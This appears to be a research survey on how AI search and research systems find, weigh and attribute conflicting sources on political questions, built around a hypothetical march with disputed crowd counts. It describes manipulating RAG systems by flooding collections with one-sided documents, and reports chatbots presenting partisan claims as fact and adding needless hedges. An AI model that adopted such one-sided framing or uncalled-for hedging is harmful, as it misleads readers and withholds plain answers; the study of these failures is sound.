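The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once. A person could accept two different crowd counts for the march if they covered different periods, but not if they covered the same moment.

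Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of five models at naming the type of conflict, with 65.3% accuracy, while the worst scored 53.1%. The researchers then tested how well each model answered when given a plain prompt, a prompt that included the type it had predicted, and a prompt that included the type the annotators had chosen. The table shows how often the strongest model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering, gave the appropriate kind of answer.

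| Type of conflict | Questions | Plain prompt | Predicted type given | True type given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

With a plain prompt, the model mishandled nearly two-thirds of the questions on which opinions or research conflicted. In a sample of failures that the researchers read, it had either given only one view or described several with a strong slant towards one. Ordinary quality checks would have missed this, because an answer that faithfully reports one side of a debate is still well supported. Across all the questions, the search results supported 96.2% of the model's factual sentences.

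Naming the type first doubled the score on these questions, so most of the failures did not come from an inability to write a fair summary. But it also made the model do slightly worse on questions without conflict, where its failures in the sample were often needless hedges, such as expressing uncertainty or mentioning other possible answers.

Whether the prediction step is worthwhile depends on what people ask. It raised scores by 37.1 percentage points on questions with conflicting opinions and lowered them by 3.7 on questions without conflict. Ignoring other question types, the step would spoil more answers than it fixed if users asked more than ten questions without conflict for each one with conflicting opinions. Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so the benchmark doesn't show the proportion in real use. A developer could avoid much of the loss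 by running the step only on political questions.

Another model graded the answers, and it agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 100. That agreement is high enough to establish a gain of 37 points, but a drop of 3.7 points amounts to about six answers and could be partly due to grading errors.

All the models in the test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models reason at greater length and probably do better, so the percentages are more useful for showing where models went wrong than for measuring current systems. But the weakness with opinions also appeared in ConflictRAG, the 2026 system that ranks documents only when they conflict on facts. Its classifier was worst at recognising conflicts of opinion.

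The benchmark has two gaps for political subjects. It puts contradictory medical studies in the same category as whether humans are good or evil, although more research could resolve the conflict between the studies. It also contains only five cases of misinformation. The researchers suggest that search engines keep most misinformation out of the top results. This may be true for questions like when a television series comes out, one of their examples, but governments work hard to get their stories into the results for political questions.

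### False stories with a source attached

CONFLICTS leaves out stories that a chatbot should simply call false, but NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on stories of exactly this kind, all spread by states. The researchers asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as though it were true. When they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

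An answer counted as a debunking if it corrected the falsehood at the beginning, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The AI summaries above search results met this standard less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories for which they appeared, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most. Google disputed the method, arguing that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

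Some of the failures NPR found show why the rule about the beginning of the answer matters. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine Le Point, and described what had been "reported". Le Point had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. The chatbot mentioned in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation from France or Ukraine.

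Meta AI had attributed the claim, but the attribution made the answer worse because it gave a fabricated story the credibility of a real magazine. Looking for the original article would have exposed the problem. The caveat was accurate but came too late to help anyone who stopped reading after the first paragraph. The researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse an answer that repeats the falsehood several times first.

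Some of these mistakes may be easy to fix. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. A research system could recheck the evidence and sources itself before it writes, at least for any claim it plans to attribute to a single source.

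## Finding the range of views and giving each its weight

Checking where a claim came from can expose a fabricated magazine report, but it can't reveal a view the search missed. A system researching the march could read only the police and ministry statements and the three newspapers, attribute every claim correctly, and still not tell readers that anyone had counted more than 40,000 people.

### What a single search misses

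*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a benchmark that measures how often searches miss a view. It has 3,208 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, with an average of 2.3 perspectives on each. A retriever, the program that picks documents for a query, succeeds on a question if its top five passages cover every perspective. The best retriever succeeded on about 40% of questions.

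The retrievers had usually found the missing views but ranked them too low. The top 100 passages from several retrievers together covered every perspective on 89% of questions when they searched a large snapshot of the web, and on 63% when they searched Wikipedia. When the retrievers returned only one side, it was more often the side that agreed with the proposition in the question. These figures are approximate because a language model decided which perspectives each passage contained, and it matched human judgements about 88% of the time.

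Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, found a similar lean using PIR, a benchmark with equal numbers of documents on each side. When retrievers found a relevant document for a neutral query about a debate claim, it supported the claim 58.5% of the time on average. All six retrievers favoured the right in a balanced collection of left, right and centre news. Dai and colleagues found the opposite lean in the sources that language models cite, so the direction probably depends on the system and the collection.

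The wording of a user's question also affects which sources a system retrieves. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,723 pairs of queries about the same news stories, one slanted left and one slanted right. One query asked whether a higher minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and its partner asked whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. The retrievers searched a collection with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles, but all six shifted towards articles that shared the query's slant. The same happened with real questions from Reddit. Two users asking about the same clash between police and marchers may therefore start with different pages, depending on which side their questions blame.

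Most modern retrievers compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two articles that disagree about the same march share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their embeddings can be close together. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) found in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* that existing embedding models match texts mainly by topic, regardless of instructions about stance. After training to distinguish stances, the models relied too heavily on words such as "supports" and "refutes" and too little on the topic. Adding stance-reversed arguments to the training data reduced this problem, but only in sufficiently powerful models.

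A simpler remedy is to search for each view separately. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 list possible perspectives on a question and ran a search for each. This improved coverage in six of eight combinations of retriever and document collection, but even the best combination covered every perspective on only 34% of questions. The method also can't find a view that the language model doesn't list.

### How early results steer the search

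An agent that searches many times could make up for a one-sided first page of results, but that page also influences what it does next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early document that supports a claim can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds opposing evidence. An agent that first read the police count might search for "40,000 marchers", find the three newspapers that repeated the figure, and decide it had enough confirmation.

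Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events. The first page of results included one document that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer, and the researchers changed only the order of the two documents. Putting the document with the wrong answer first made nine of the models more likely to adopt that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the tenth model's result unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

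In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 40 points each, mainly because they retrieved less of the opposing evidence. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence in most cases, but their accuracy still fell by more than 20 points.

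Telling an agent to look for opposing evidence doesn't reliably make it more accurate. The instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, but with the same instruction MiniMax opened more opposing documents and became 10.5 points less accurate. These agents had small search budgets and read documents of about 18 words, so the effects may differ in size with long political articles.

*Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the agent searches. Its system, HypoSearch, proposes up to five hypotheses, investigates each in a separate search, and compares the evidence before answering. On a set of difficult search puzzles, it raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running five independent searches and taking the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain came from searching more than once, though HypoSearch used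 fewer tool calls than five full searches.

For the march, one search could start from the police count, another from the organisers' count and a third from independent estimates. HypoSearch is then meant to arrive at one answer, which suits a puzzle. A system for political questions would also need to keep the evidence from the searches whose answers it didn't choose.

### Estimating what the unread documents say

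Xiao and colleagues offer a way to check whether the documents an agent read are typical of the candidate pool, their term for all the documents it could have read. Each document gets a score from −1, for evidence against a claim, to 1, for evidence in favour. The goal is to estimate the average score of the whole pool. Averaging only the documents the agent opened could give a biased estimate, because the agent did not choose them at random.

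Suppose a pool has five favourable documents that each score 1 and five unfavourable ones that each score −1, so the pool's average is 0. Whenever the agent opens a document, it has an 18% chance of choosing each favourable one and a 2% chance of choosing each unfavourable one. About nine in ten of the documents it opens will be favourable, so the average score of all the documents it opens will be about 0.8.

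The correction divides each document's score by the pool size times the chance of choosing that document. A favourable document then counts as 1/(10 × 0.18), or 0.56, and an unfavourable one as −1/(10 × 0.02), or −5. If the agent opens nine favourable documents and one unfavourable one, the corrected scores add up to 0, which matches the pool.

Short searches make this correction unstable. An agent that opens two documents will usually find two favourable ones, which gives an estimate of 0.56. If it finds one of each, the estimate is −2.2, which is off the scale. Xiao and colleagues therefore predict every document's score before the search and use the opened documents to correct the prediction:

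estimate = *m̄* + (*λ*/*K*) ∑ (*Y* − *m*) / (*N* × *p* × *s*)

*m̄* is the average predicted score for the pool. For each opened document, *Y* is its actual score, *m* is its predicted score, *p* is the chance of choosing it, and *s* is the chance that the search would last until that point. *N* is the number of documents in the pool, and *K* is the maximum number the agent can open. The factor *λ*, which was about one half in the main tests, limits the size of the correction.

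The first test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of medical reviews. The correction reduced the average error by 9%, from 0.174 to 0.158. The researchers also ran each search twice, once with the favourable studies ranked first and once with the unfavourable ones first. The gap between the two estimates fell by 39%, from 0.245 to 0.148.

The improvement was much larger on 36 claims from PERSPECTRUM, a set of debate claims with evidence for and against each. The researchers used the public agent Open Deep Research and made the estimates after it had opened two documents. The average error fell from 0.573 to 0.229, and the effect of ranking fell by 87%. But the predictions without information from the opened documents had an error of only 0.240.

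A longer PERSPECTRUM test, with up to ten documents, was less encouraging. The correction reduced the average error from 0.411 to 0.310, but it got the overall direction of the evidence wrong in 52% of cases, compared with 42% for the plain average. Always guessing the average from a separate set of questions gave a smaller error, 0.279. Removing the adjustment for how likely the agent was to choose each document barely changed the error but nearly tripled the effect of ranking. The method therefore does more to stabilize an estimate than to improve its accuracy.

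It also needs a known pool of documents and a record of the probability of choosing each one. A developer can provide both for a fixed archive, but not for a search of the open web.

### When some documents are out of reach

Some documents have no chance of being read because they are behind a paywall, in a language the system doesn't search, or deleted by a censor. No correction can recover their scores, but it is possible to calculate how much they could matter. If a share *ρ* of the pool is inaccessible and the reachable documents have an average score of *θ*, the average for the whole pool lies between

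(1 − *ρ*)*θ* − *ρ* and (1 − *ρ*)*θ* + *ρ*

Suppose 20% of the pool is inaccessible and the reachable documents average 0.5. The reachable documents contribute 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, to the overall average. The true average would be 0.2 if every inaccessible document scored −1 and 0.6 if they all scored 1, so the evidence in the pool is favourable on average either way. If more than a third of the pool were inaccessible, a reachable average of 0.5 would not be enough to tell which way the whole pool leaned.

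The calculated range can be too wide to be useful. In one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The range always included the true average, but one based on that share would cover about 96% of the scale.

For a real march, nobody knows how many documents are missing. A developer can still try several values of *ρ* and see how large a missing share would change the conclusion. If a government had blocked most of the organisers' websites, even a strong lean among the remaining pages would be weak evidence about the full pool.

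### Comparing the spread of opinion

An average can hide disagreement, because a pool split evenly between strong support and strong opposition has the same average, 0, as a pool in which every document is neutral. The Wasserstein distance instead compares whole distributions. It is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the share of documents that has to move multiplied by how far it moves.

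Suppose 60% of a pool scores 1 and 40% scores −1, but the documents a system reads are split 90% to 10%. To make the two distributions match, 30% of the documents would have to move from 1 to −1, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. In this case the gap between the averages, 0.8 and 0.2, is also 0.6. But if a pool were evenly split between 1 and −1 and the system read only neutral documents, both averages would be 0 while the Wasserstein distance would be 1.

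Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, use this distance to test whether a RAG system finds a representative range of opinions. They argue that most RAG research assumes every question has one right answer. More evidence should narrow the answer to a factual question, but when the question is what people think, it should show more clearly how their opinions differ. Of the 36 RAG benchmarks they examined, only one tested whether systems could summarise differing opinions.

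The Opinion-Aware RAG system adds information about opinions to documents before indexing them. A language model splits each document by topic and labels each part with the sentiment, its intensity, the emotions expressed and the type of evidence. It can also record details about the document's author. If a marcher's blog post condemned the police but praised the organisers, the system would store a negative entry about the police and a positive one about the organisers.

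The researchers tried this on a forum for online sellers and on reviews of three hotels. Compared with standard RAG, it reduced the Wasserstein distance between the sentiment of the retrieved documents and that of the whole collection by 18% for the forum and by 24% to 48% for the hotels. Five of the researchers' colleagues compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum and judged that the new system's answer better reflected diverse opinions in 79% of cases.

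The forum results also showed less variety among authors. The share of business-size groups represented fell from 78% to 68%, and the share of experience levels fell from 81% to 76%. But some of the standard system's apparent variety came from irrelevant posts, and among documents that discussed the topic, the new system covered more business sizes and experience levels.

The researchers did not test political topics, and they chose topics on which opinions were already mixed. Splitting documents by topic produced much of the benefit even without the opinion labels. A more serious limitation for political questions is that the system treats the collection as a fair sample of opinion, which the researchers acknowledge it may not be. People who write about a march are unlikely to be typical of the public, so a system that matched the published opinions perfectly would still give the most weight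 to whoever published most.

### Four measures of due weight

Due weight means giving a view space and prominence in proportion to its standing, and stating how that standing is measured. Even a simple average depends on a choice of how to weight sources. Xiao and colleagues weight every document equally, but they call this a convention and say that others could give more weight to better sources or less to duplicates.

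Counting copies as separate sources can reverse the result. For example, the police statement and the three newspapers support the claim that fewer than 50,000 people marched, while the organisers and the university contradict it. If support scores 1 and contradiction scores −1, the average across the six documents is 0.33. If the newspapers count as copies of the police statement, there are only three sources, and the average is −0.33.

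The table compares four measures of standing.

| Measure | Weight for each count of the march | How someone could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | Two-thirds for the police count, or one-third if copies are merged | Publish more documents |
| Share of the public | Depends on how many people believe each count | Ask loaded poll questions, submit fake comments or intimidate respondents |
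| Share of relevant experts | Most for the university's count, if crowd counters are the relevant experts | Recruit signatories from other fields, or dismiss experts who disagree |
| Strength of evidence | Most for the university's count, because others can check the photographs | Withhold or fake photographs, or fund only favourable studies |

The number of documents published about a view is the easiest measure of its weight to calculate but usually the worst, because it depends on money and effort as well as support.

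Polls are a good way to measure how common an opinion is. If a poll finds that 60% of residents support the marchers' demands, a report should say so and name the poll's source. The figure doesn't show whether the demands are just or how many people marched. The system also has to decide whose opinions to count, because city residents, the country as a whole, and the people the demands would affect could give different answers. In a country that punishes dissent, poll results may mostly reflect people's caution about saying what they think.

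The share of experts who hold a view depends heavily on who counts as an expert. The Oregon Petition, which disputed that greenhouse gases were causing harmful warming, collected more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees, very few of whom were climate scientists. For the march, police commanders might favour a different count from researchers who study crowds.

Strength of evidence is the best measure for factual claims because it is the only one that directly concerns whether they are true. It is also the hardest to apply, and whoever controls the evidence can affect what is available. If the police had banned drones from the route, the aerial photographs might not exist. A language model can also mistake a detailed, confident article for a well-supported one.

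A report on the march could therefore use different measures for different claims. It could give most space to the university's count because of the evidence behind it, and use a poll to show how many residents support the cause. It could explain how courts or researchers use the word "riot", then report who applies it to this event. Naming each measure would let readers object to it.

### Manipulation by mass publication

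A campaign can easily change the number of documents. If the organisers' supporters published 20 articles repeating the figure of 150,000, that figure's share of the documents about the march would rise from one in six to 21 in 26. Merging copies would help if all the articles cited the organisers' statement, but not if a language model had given each article different wording and its own invented witness.

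The articles don't even have to contain anything false. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection and asked a RAG system 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. Human reviewers checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources. Another language model scored each answer 1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

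With no added documents, the average score was 0.04. Adding two supporting documents per topic, about 6% of the topic's debate material, raised it to 0.12. Adding seven, about 19%, raised it to 0.37, while adding seven opposing documents lowered it to −0.33. Fact-checking would not have prevented these shifts, because the problem was which facts were selected.

Yang and colleagues then tested a quota. A small classifier sorted the retrieved documents by stance, and the system gave the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, when available. With seven supporting documents added per topic, the quota reduced the average score from 0.37 to 0.15. Warning the model that its sources might be one-sided, without the quota, reduced it to 0.26, and combining the two reduced it to 0.02. Without any manipulation, the combined method also raised the coverage of arguments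 from 4.0 to 4.5 on a five-point scale.

The quota ignores how many documents each side has published, so it suits only questions that are really open. A system that used it to ask whether vaccines cause autism would create false balance. The quota is also designed for disputes with two sides, but the march has three competing counts. A quota based on independent original sources would work better for the march. The police, the organisers and the university team would each get one place, however many articles repeat their figures.

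Campaigns can also fake public support. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and a college student had submitted 7.7 million against it. Because these two operations produced most of the comments, a system could not have reliably measured public opinion by counting them.

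Weighing claims by evidence offers more protection, since 20 more articles add no new photographs. But a system can weigh only the evidence it retrieves. If those articles fill the first page of results and the university's study is on the third, the system may never open the study.

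## Keeping the attribution in the written report

An AI research system can find every crowd count for the march, record who made each one, and still leave the disagreement out of its report. The notes have a field for the speaker, but when the model turns them into paragraphs, it has to decide sentence by sentence whether to name the speaker. Leaving the name out nearly always makes the sentence shorter and smoother.

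### How speakers disappear

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, have collected many examples. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) classifies the errors they found.

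In the clearest cases of lost attribution, an AI states one party's claim as fact. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot replied that the US was matching the tariffs of its trading partners. That was the White House's explanation, and several economists had rejected it. Copilot also stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees of modern times, using an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra as its source. Interviews are risky to summarize because the speaker's name may appear only once, at the top of the page.

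A report can also attribute a claim to the wrong speaker. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported what critics said. In the march example, the same mistake would attribute the police figure to a newspaper and make it look like an independent estimate.

Sometimes a report keeps the attribution but describes the speaker too vaguely to be useful. Perplexity attributed a remark about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

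AI answers also leave out qualifications. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which makes the effect look rare. According to the source, only 29 of those events had enough data for a detailed study, and climate change had intensified 25 of the 29. Other qualifications appear too late, like the caveat in the sixth paragraph of a Meta AI answer that NPR tested.

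Only 6% of the answers in the EBU study had a significant problem with separating opinion from fact, but some of the 30 questions were easy. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers about whether Orbán is a dictator had a significant problem of some kind, compared with 14% of the answers about where Elon Musk is from.

### One paragraph, written twice

Suppose the organisers' statement about the march said that some marchers threw stones after police fired tear gas. A careless system might write:

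> Police dispersed a riot of 40,000 people on Saturday after marchers attacked officers. Organisers claimed a turnout of 150,000 but admitted that marchers threw stones. Experts dispute the organisers' figure. Some details of the event remain contested.

A better version would be:

> About 65,000 people were marching at the busiest moment on Saturday. A university team counted them from aerial photographs of the whole route. The police, who answer to the ministry, said 40,000 people attended, and the organisers said 150,000, but neither explained how they counted. Police fired tear gas and some marchers threw stones. The ministry says the stones came first, the organisers say the tear gas did, and no recording has settled the question. The ministry calls the event a riot, and the organisers call it a peaceful protest.

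The careless version opens by repeating the official crowd estimate, the official word for the event and the official order of events without attributing them to anyone. The rewrite attributes each of these claims to whoever made it. It states the university's count as fact because the photographs support it, and explains the counting method so that readers can judge it. It also states as fact that police fired tear gas and that marchers threw stones, since both sides accept this.

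"Experts dispute the organisers' figure" is true but one-sided, because the university's count also contradicts the police figure. Giving the university's count makes both disagreements obvious.

Adding "who answer to the ministry" lets readers see an interest that the word "police" doesn't reveal. The organisers don't need a similar phrase, because it is already clear from the word "organisers" that they have a stake in the turnout.

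The careless version ends with a qualification but doesn't specify which claims it applies to. Readers could take "some details" to mean the time the march ended. The rewrite puts each doubt next to the claim it affects.

The rewrite still isn't perfectly even, since it gives the ministry's side first in both disputes with the organisers. It is also two and a half times as long, which is a drawback in a summary. If there is room for only one sentence about the crowd, a system could still give all three counts and name who made each.

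### Said, claimed and admitted

"Said" reports only that someone made a statement. "Claimed" also suggests that the writer doubts the statement, which is why Wikipedia's style guide warns editors about the word. "Admitted" suggests that the statement is true and that the speaker was reluctant to make it. In the careless paragraph, "admitted" turns the organisers' complaint that police fired first into a confession that marchers threw stones.

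Linguists test for such hidden suggestions by making the sentence negative. "The organisers did not say that marchers threw stones" leaves open whether anyone threw any. "The organisers did not admit that marchers threw stones" still suggests that marchers did. Because "admit" implies this claim without any sentence stating it, a program that checks the report's factual statements could easily miss it.

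"Noted", "pointed out" and "revealed" also present a statement as true. "Confirmed" suggests that someone checked, but a ministry that "confirmed" the police figure might only have read the police press release.

Uneven use of attribution verbs probably does the most harm. A report in which police always "say" things and organisers always "claim" them is biased, even if every attribution is correct. The safest rule is to use the same neutral verb for everyone and present the evidence for any doubt. "Admitted" can be accurate, for example if the police first denied firing first and later changed their account, but reporting both statements with their dates would tell readers more. Developers can test for this bias by swapping the parties' names in the notes and generating the report again. If the new report uses "claimed" for statements now attributed to the organisers but originally made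 by the police, the model is choosing the verb based on the speaker.

### A name without an affiliation

Naming a source doesn't help much when its name is misleading. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico under the headline "'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms". "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises the results. NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and collected 168 answers. In 48.2% of them, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

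ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so those figures represent 17 and seven answers, and the smaller differences among the other five chatbots mean little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks had published much more during the period, so this gap isn't good evidence of a left-leaning bias in the chatbots.

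Two of the publications covered Alaska's Senate race. A local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, reported that the group American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. "According to The Alaska Navigator" would be a correct attribution but would still give most readers the wrong idea about the source. Adding "a site from the Republican-aligned group One Nation" would fix that.

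NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it found, a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That doesn't make the count wrong, and others could repeat the test. But because NewsGuard chose the sites and the prompts, the 48.2% is not an estimate of how often chatbots cite such sites when people ask ordinary election questions.

Sometimes a source's affiliation is unknown. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted key races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. If a system uses such a site, it can at least write that the site's owner is unknown, which is a reason for caution.

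### What a citation tells the reader

Links in an AI product's answers help only if the linked pages support the sentences that cite them and someone opens those pages. Companies often point to these links when responding to complaints about attribution.

In the EBU study, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems, such as missing sources or links to pages that didn't contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called some of these links "ceremonial citations", because they look like thorough research but don't support the text. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 54% of Gemini's answers, evaluators found sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to" a broadcaster followed by a link to a different outlet. The study's prompts asked the assistants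 to use the broadcaster's own content where possible, which may have led Gemini to add the broadcaster's name.

These answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants had already been improving. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU was still using the 2025 results when it called for rules on AI-generated news in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

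Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports newer results from Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how many answers had a problem with sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

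In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked individual claims instead of whole answers. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026, split Google's AI summaries into 98,020 claims, and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% conflicted with the cited text, and for another 7% the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim.

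Google's summaries were not necessarily three times as reliable as the assistants in the EBU study. At a rate of 11%, an answer with ten claims would average about one unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so choosing more reputable pages would not solve the problem. Because Google shows fewer summaries for politically sensitive searches, the results mostly describe other subjects.

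A supported claim can still lack an attribution, so the 89% of claims that passed don't show how often readers learned who was speaking.

If a sentence leaves out information about its source, few readers would find it by following a link. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used a month of browsing data from a panel of 900 people in the US. The panelists clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI summary.

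### Measuring whether a report shows a conflict

Many automatic checks accept a claim if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that compares every claim with every document separately. A language model splits the report into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A document that supports only part of a claim counts as supporting it. The method then calculates two scores, both of which are better when lower:

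conflict count = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

conflict ratio = average of *D*⁻ / (*D*⁺ + *D*⁻) across the claims

*D*⁺ is the number of documents that support a claim and *D*⁻ is the number that contradict it.

Of the six documents about the march, four support the claim "40,000 people marched" and two contradict it, so the claim counts as a conflict and has a ratio of 2/6, or 0.33. No document contradicts the claim "Estimates of the crowd ranged from 40,000 to 150,000", so its ratio is 0. A report with only these two claims would have a conflict count of 0.5 and a conflict ratio of 0.17.

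Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labelling method correctly determined whether documents conflicted over a claim in 93% of 2,293 test cases. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to mistakes in the test data.

They then tested whether models write more balanced reports if asked. Three models each wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious topics, using documents that disagreed. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, another briefly asked the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and a third gave detailed rules, including one to attribute information. The table shows the conflict count for each.

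| Model | Plain prompt | Brief request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The brief request lowered the count by less than two percentage points for every model, and Qwen3's reports scored worse with the detailed rules than with the plain prompt.

Asking for balance may seem nearly useless partly because of how conflicts are measured. If a report states that police counted 40,000 people and the organisers counted 150,000, the method may split the sentence into two claims and mark both as conflicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the detailed rules didn't help. This is a serious flaw for political reports, because no document denies that the police gave their figure. A better version would keep the speaker as part of the claim. Without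 that change, a developer who trained a model to lower its conflict score could teach it to avoid precise attributions.

The measure may be more useful for finding passages to revise. Liu and colleagues had four models answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, then told them which claims conflicted and asked them to answer again. Overall accuracy rose by one to four points. On the questions with conflicts, the models corrected 37% to 74% of their wrong answers and changed fewer than 4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

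One of the answers that went from right to wrong was about chewing gum in Singapore, where the law bans importing and selling gum but not chewing it. The model changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents stated that chewing was illegal too. ConflictScore gives every document the same weight, so it can show a model that sources disagree but not which are reliable or independent.

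### Viewpoints in a separate box

In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times began publishing AI-generated boxes called "Insights" below opinion columns and other pieces with a point of view. Each box placed the article on a left-right scale, summarised its argument and listed different views on the topic. The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, promoted the feature as a way to show readers a wider range of perspectives. Journalists did not review the boxes before publication.

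The feature caused a scandal almost immediately. The columnist Gustavo Arellano had written about Anaheim, a Californian city whose voters removed Ku Klux Klan members from the city council in 1925. Under the heading for different views, the box on his column included the claim that local histories sometimes portrayed the 1920s Klan as a white Protestant response to social change, not as an explicitly hateful movement. Many readers took this as a defence of the Klan, and the newspaper removed the box.

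Arellano, who had covered the area for decades, said that the statement was accurate, because local people had long played down what the Klan was. The sentence cited "local historical accounts" but didn't identify them or their authors, so readers couldn't tell whether the accounts came from historians or the Klan's apologists. The heading did more harm, because it made a description of how people had excused the Klan look like a reply to a column that condemned the Klan.

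The labels also had problems. One box gave a "Center Left" label to an essay that warned about the use of AI in historical documentaries, a subject with no obvious place on a left-right scale.

Human editors could have caught both mistakes, but the format made them likely. A box with a space for opposing views encourages the model to find some, even when the question is settled. The instructions should say that the model can leave the space empty.

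## What neutrality means and how it is tested

People mean different things by neutrality. A report could count as neutral because it gives each side equal space, holds each side to the same standards, leaves readers' opinions unchanged, or is accepted by people on every side. This is partly why leaving an opposing-views box empty because a question is settled will seem fair to some readers and biased to others.

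### Four meanings applied to the march

Suppose neither the police nor the organisers explained how they counted the crowd. A system that gives each side 50 words but points out this omission only for the organisers is holding the two sides to different standards, even though it gives them equal space.

Applying the same standards to both sides can produce a lopsided report. If all three counts describe the busiest moment, the university's photographs suggest that the organisers' figure was 85,000 too high and the police figure 25,000 too low. A system that reports both errors treats the two sides alike, but the organisers' supporters will probably like the report less.

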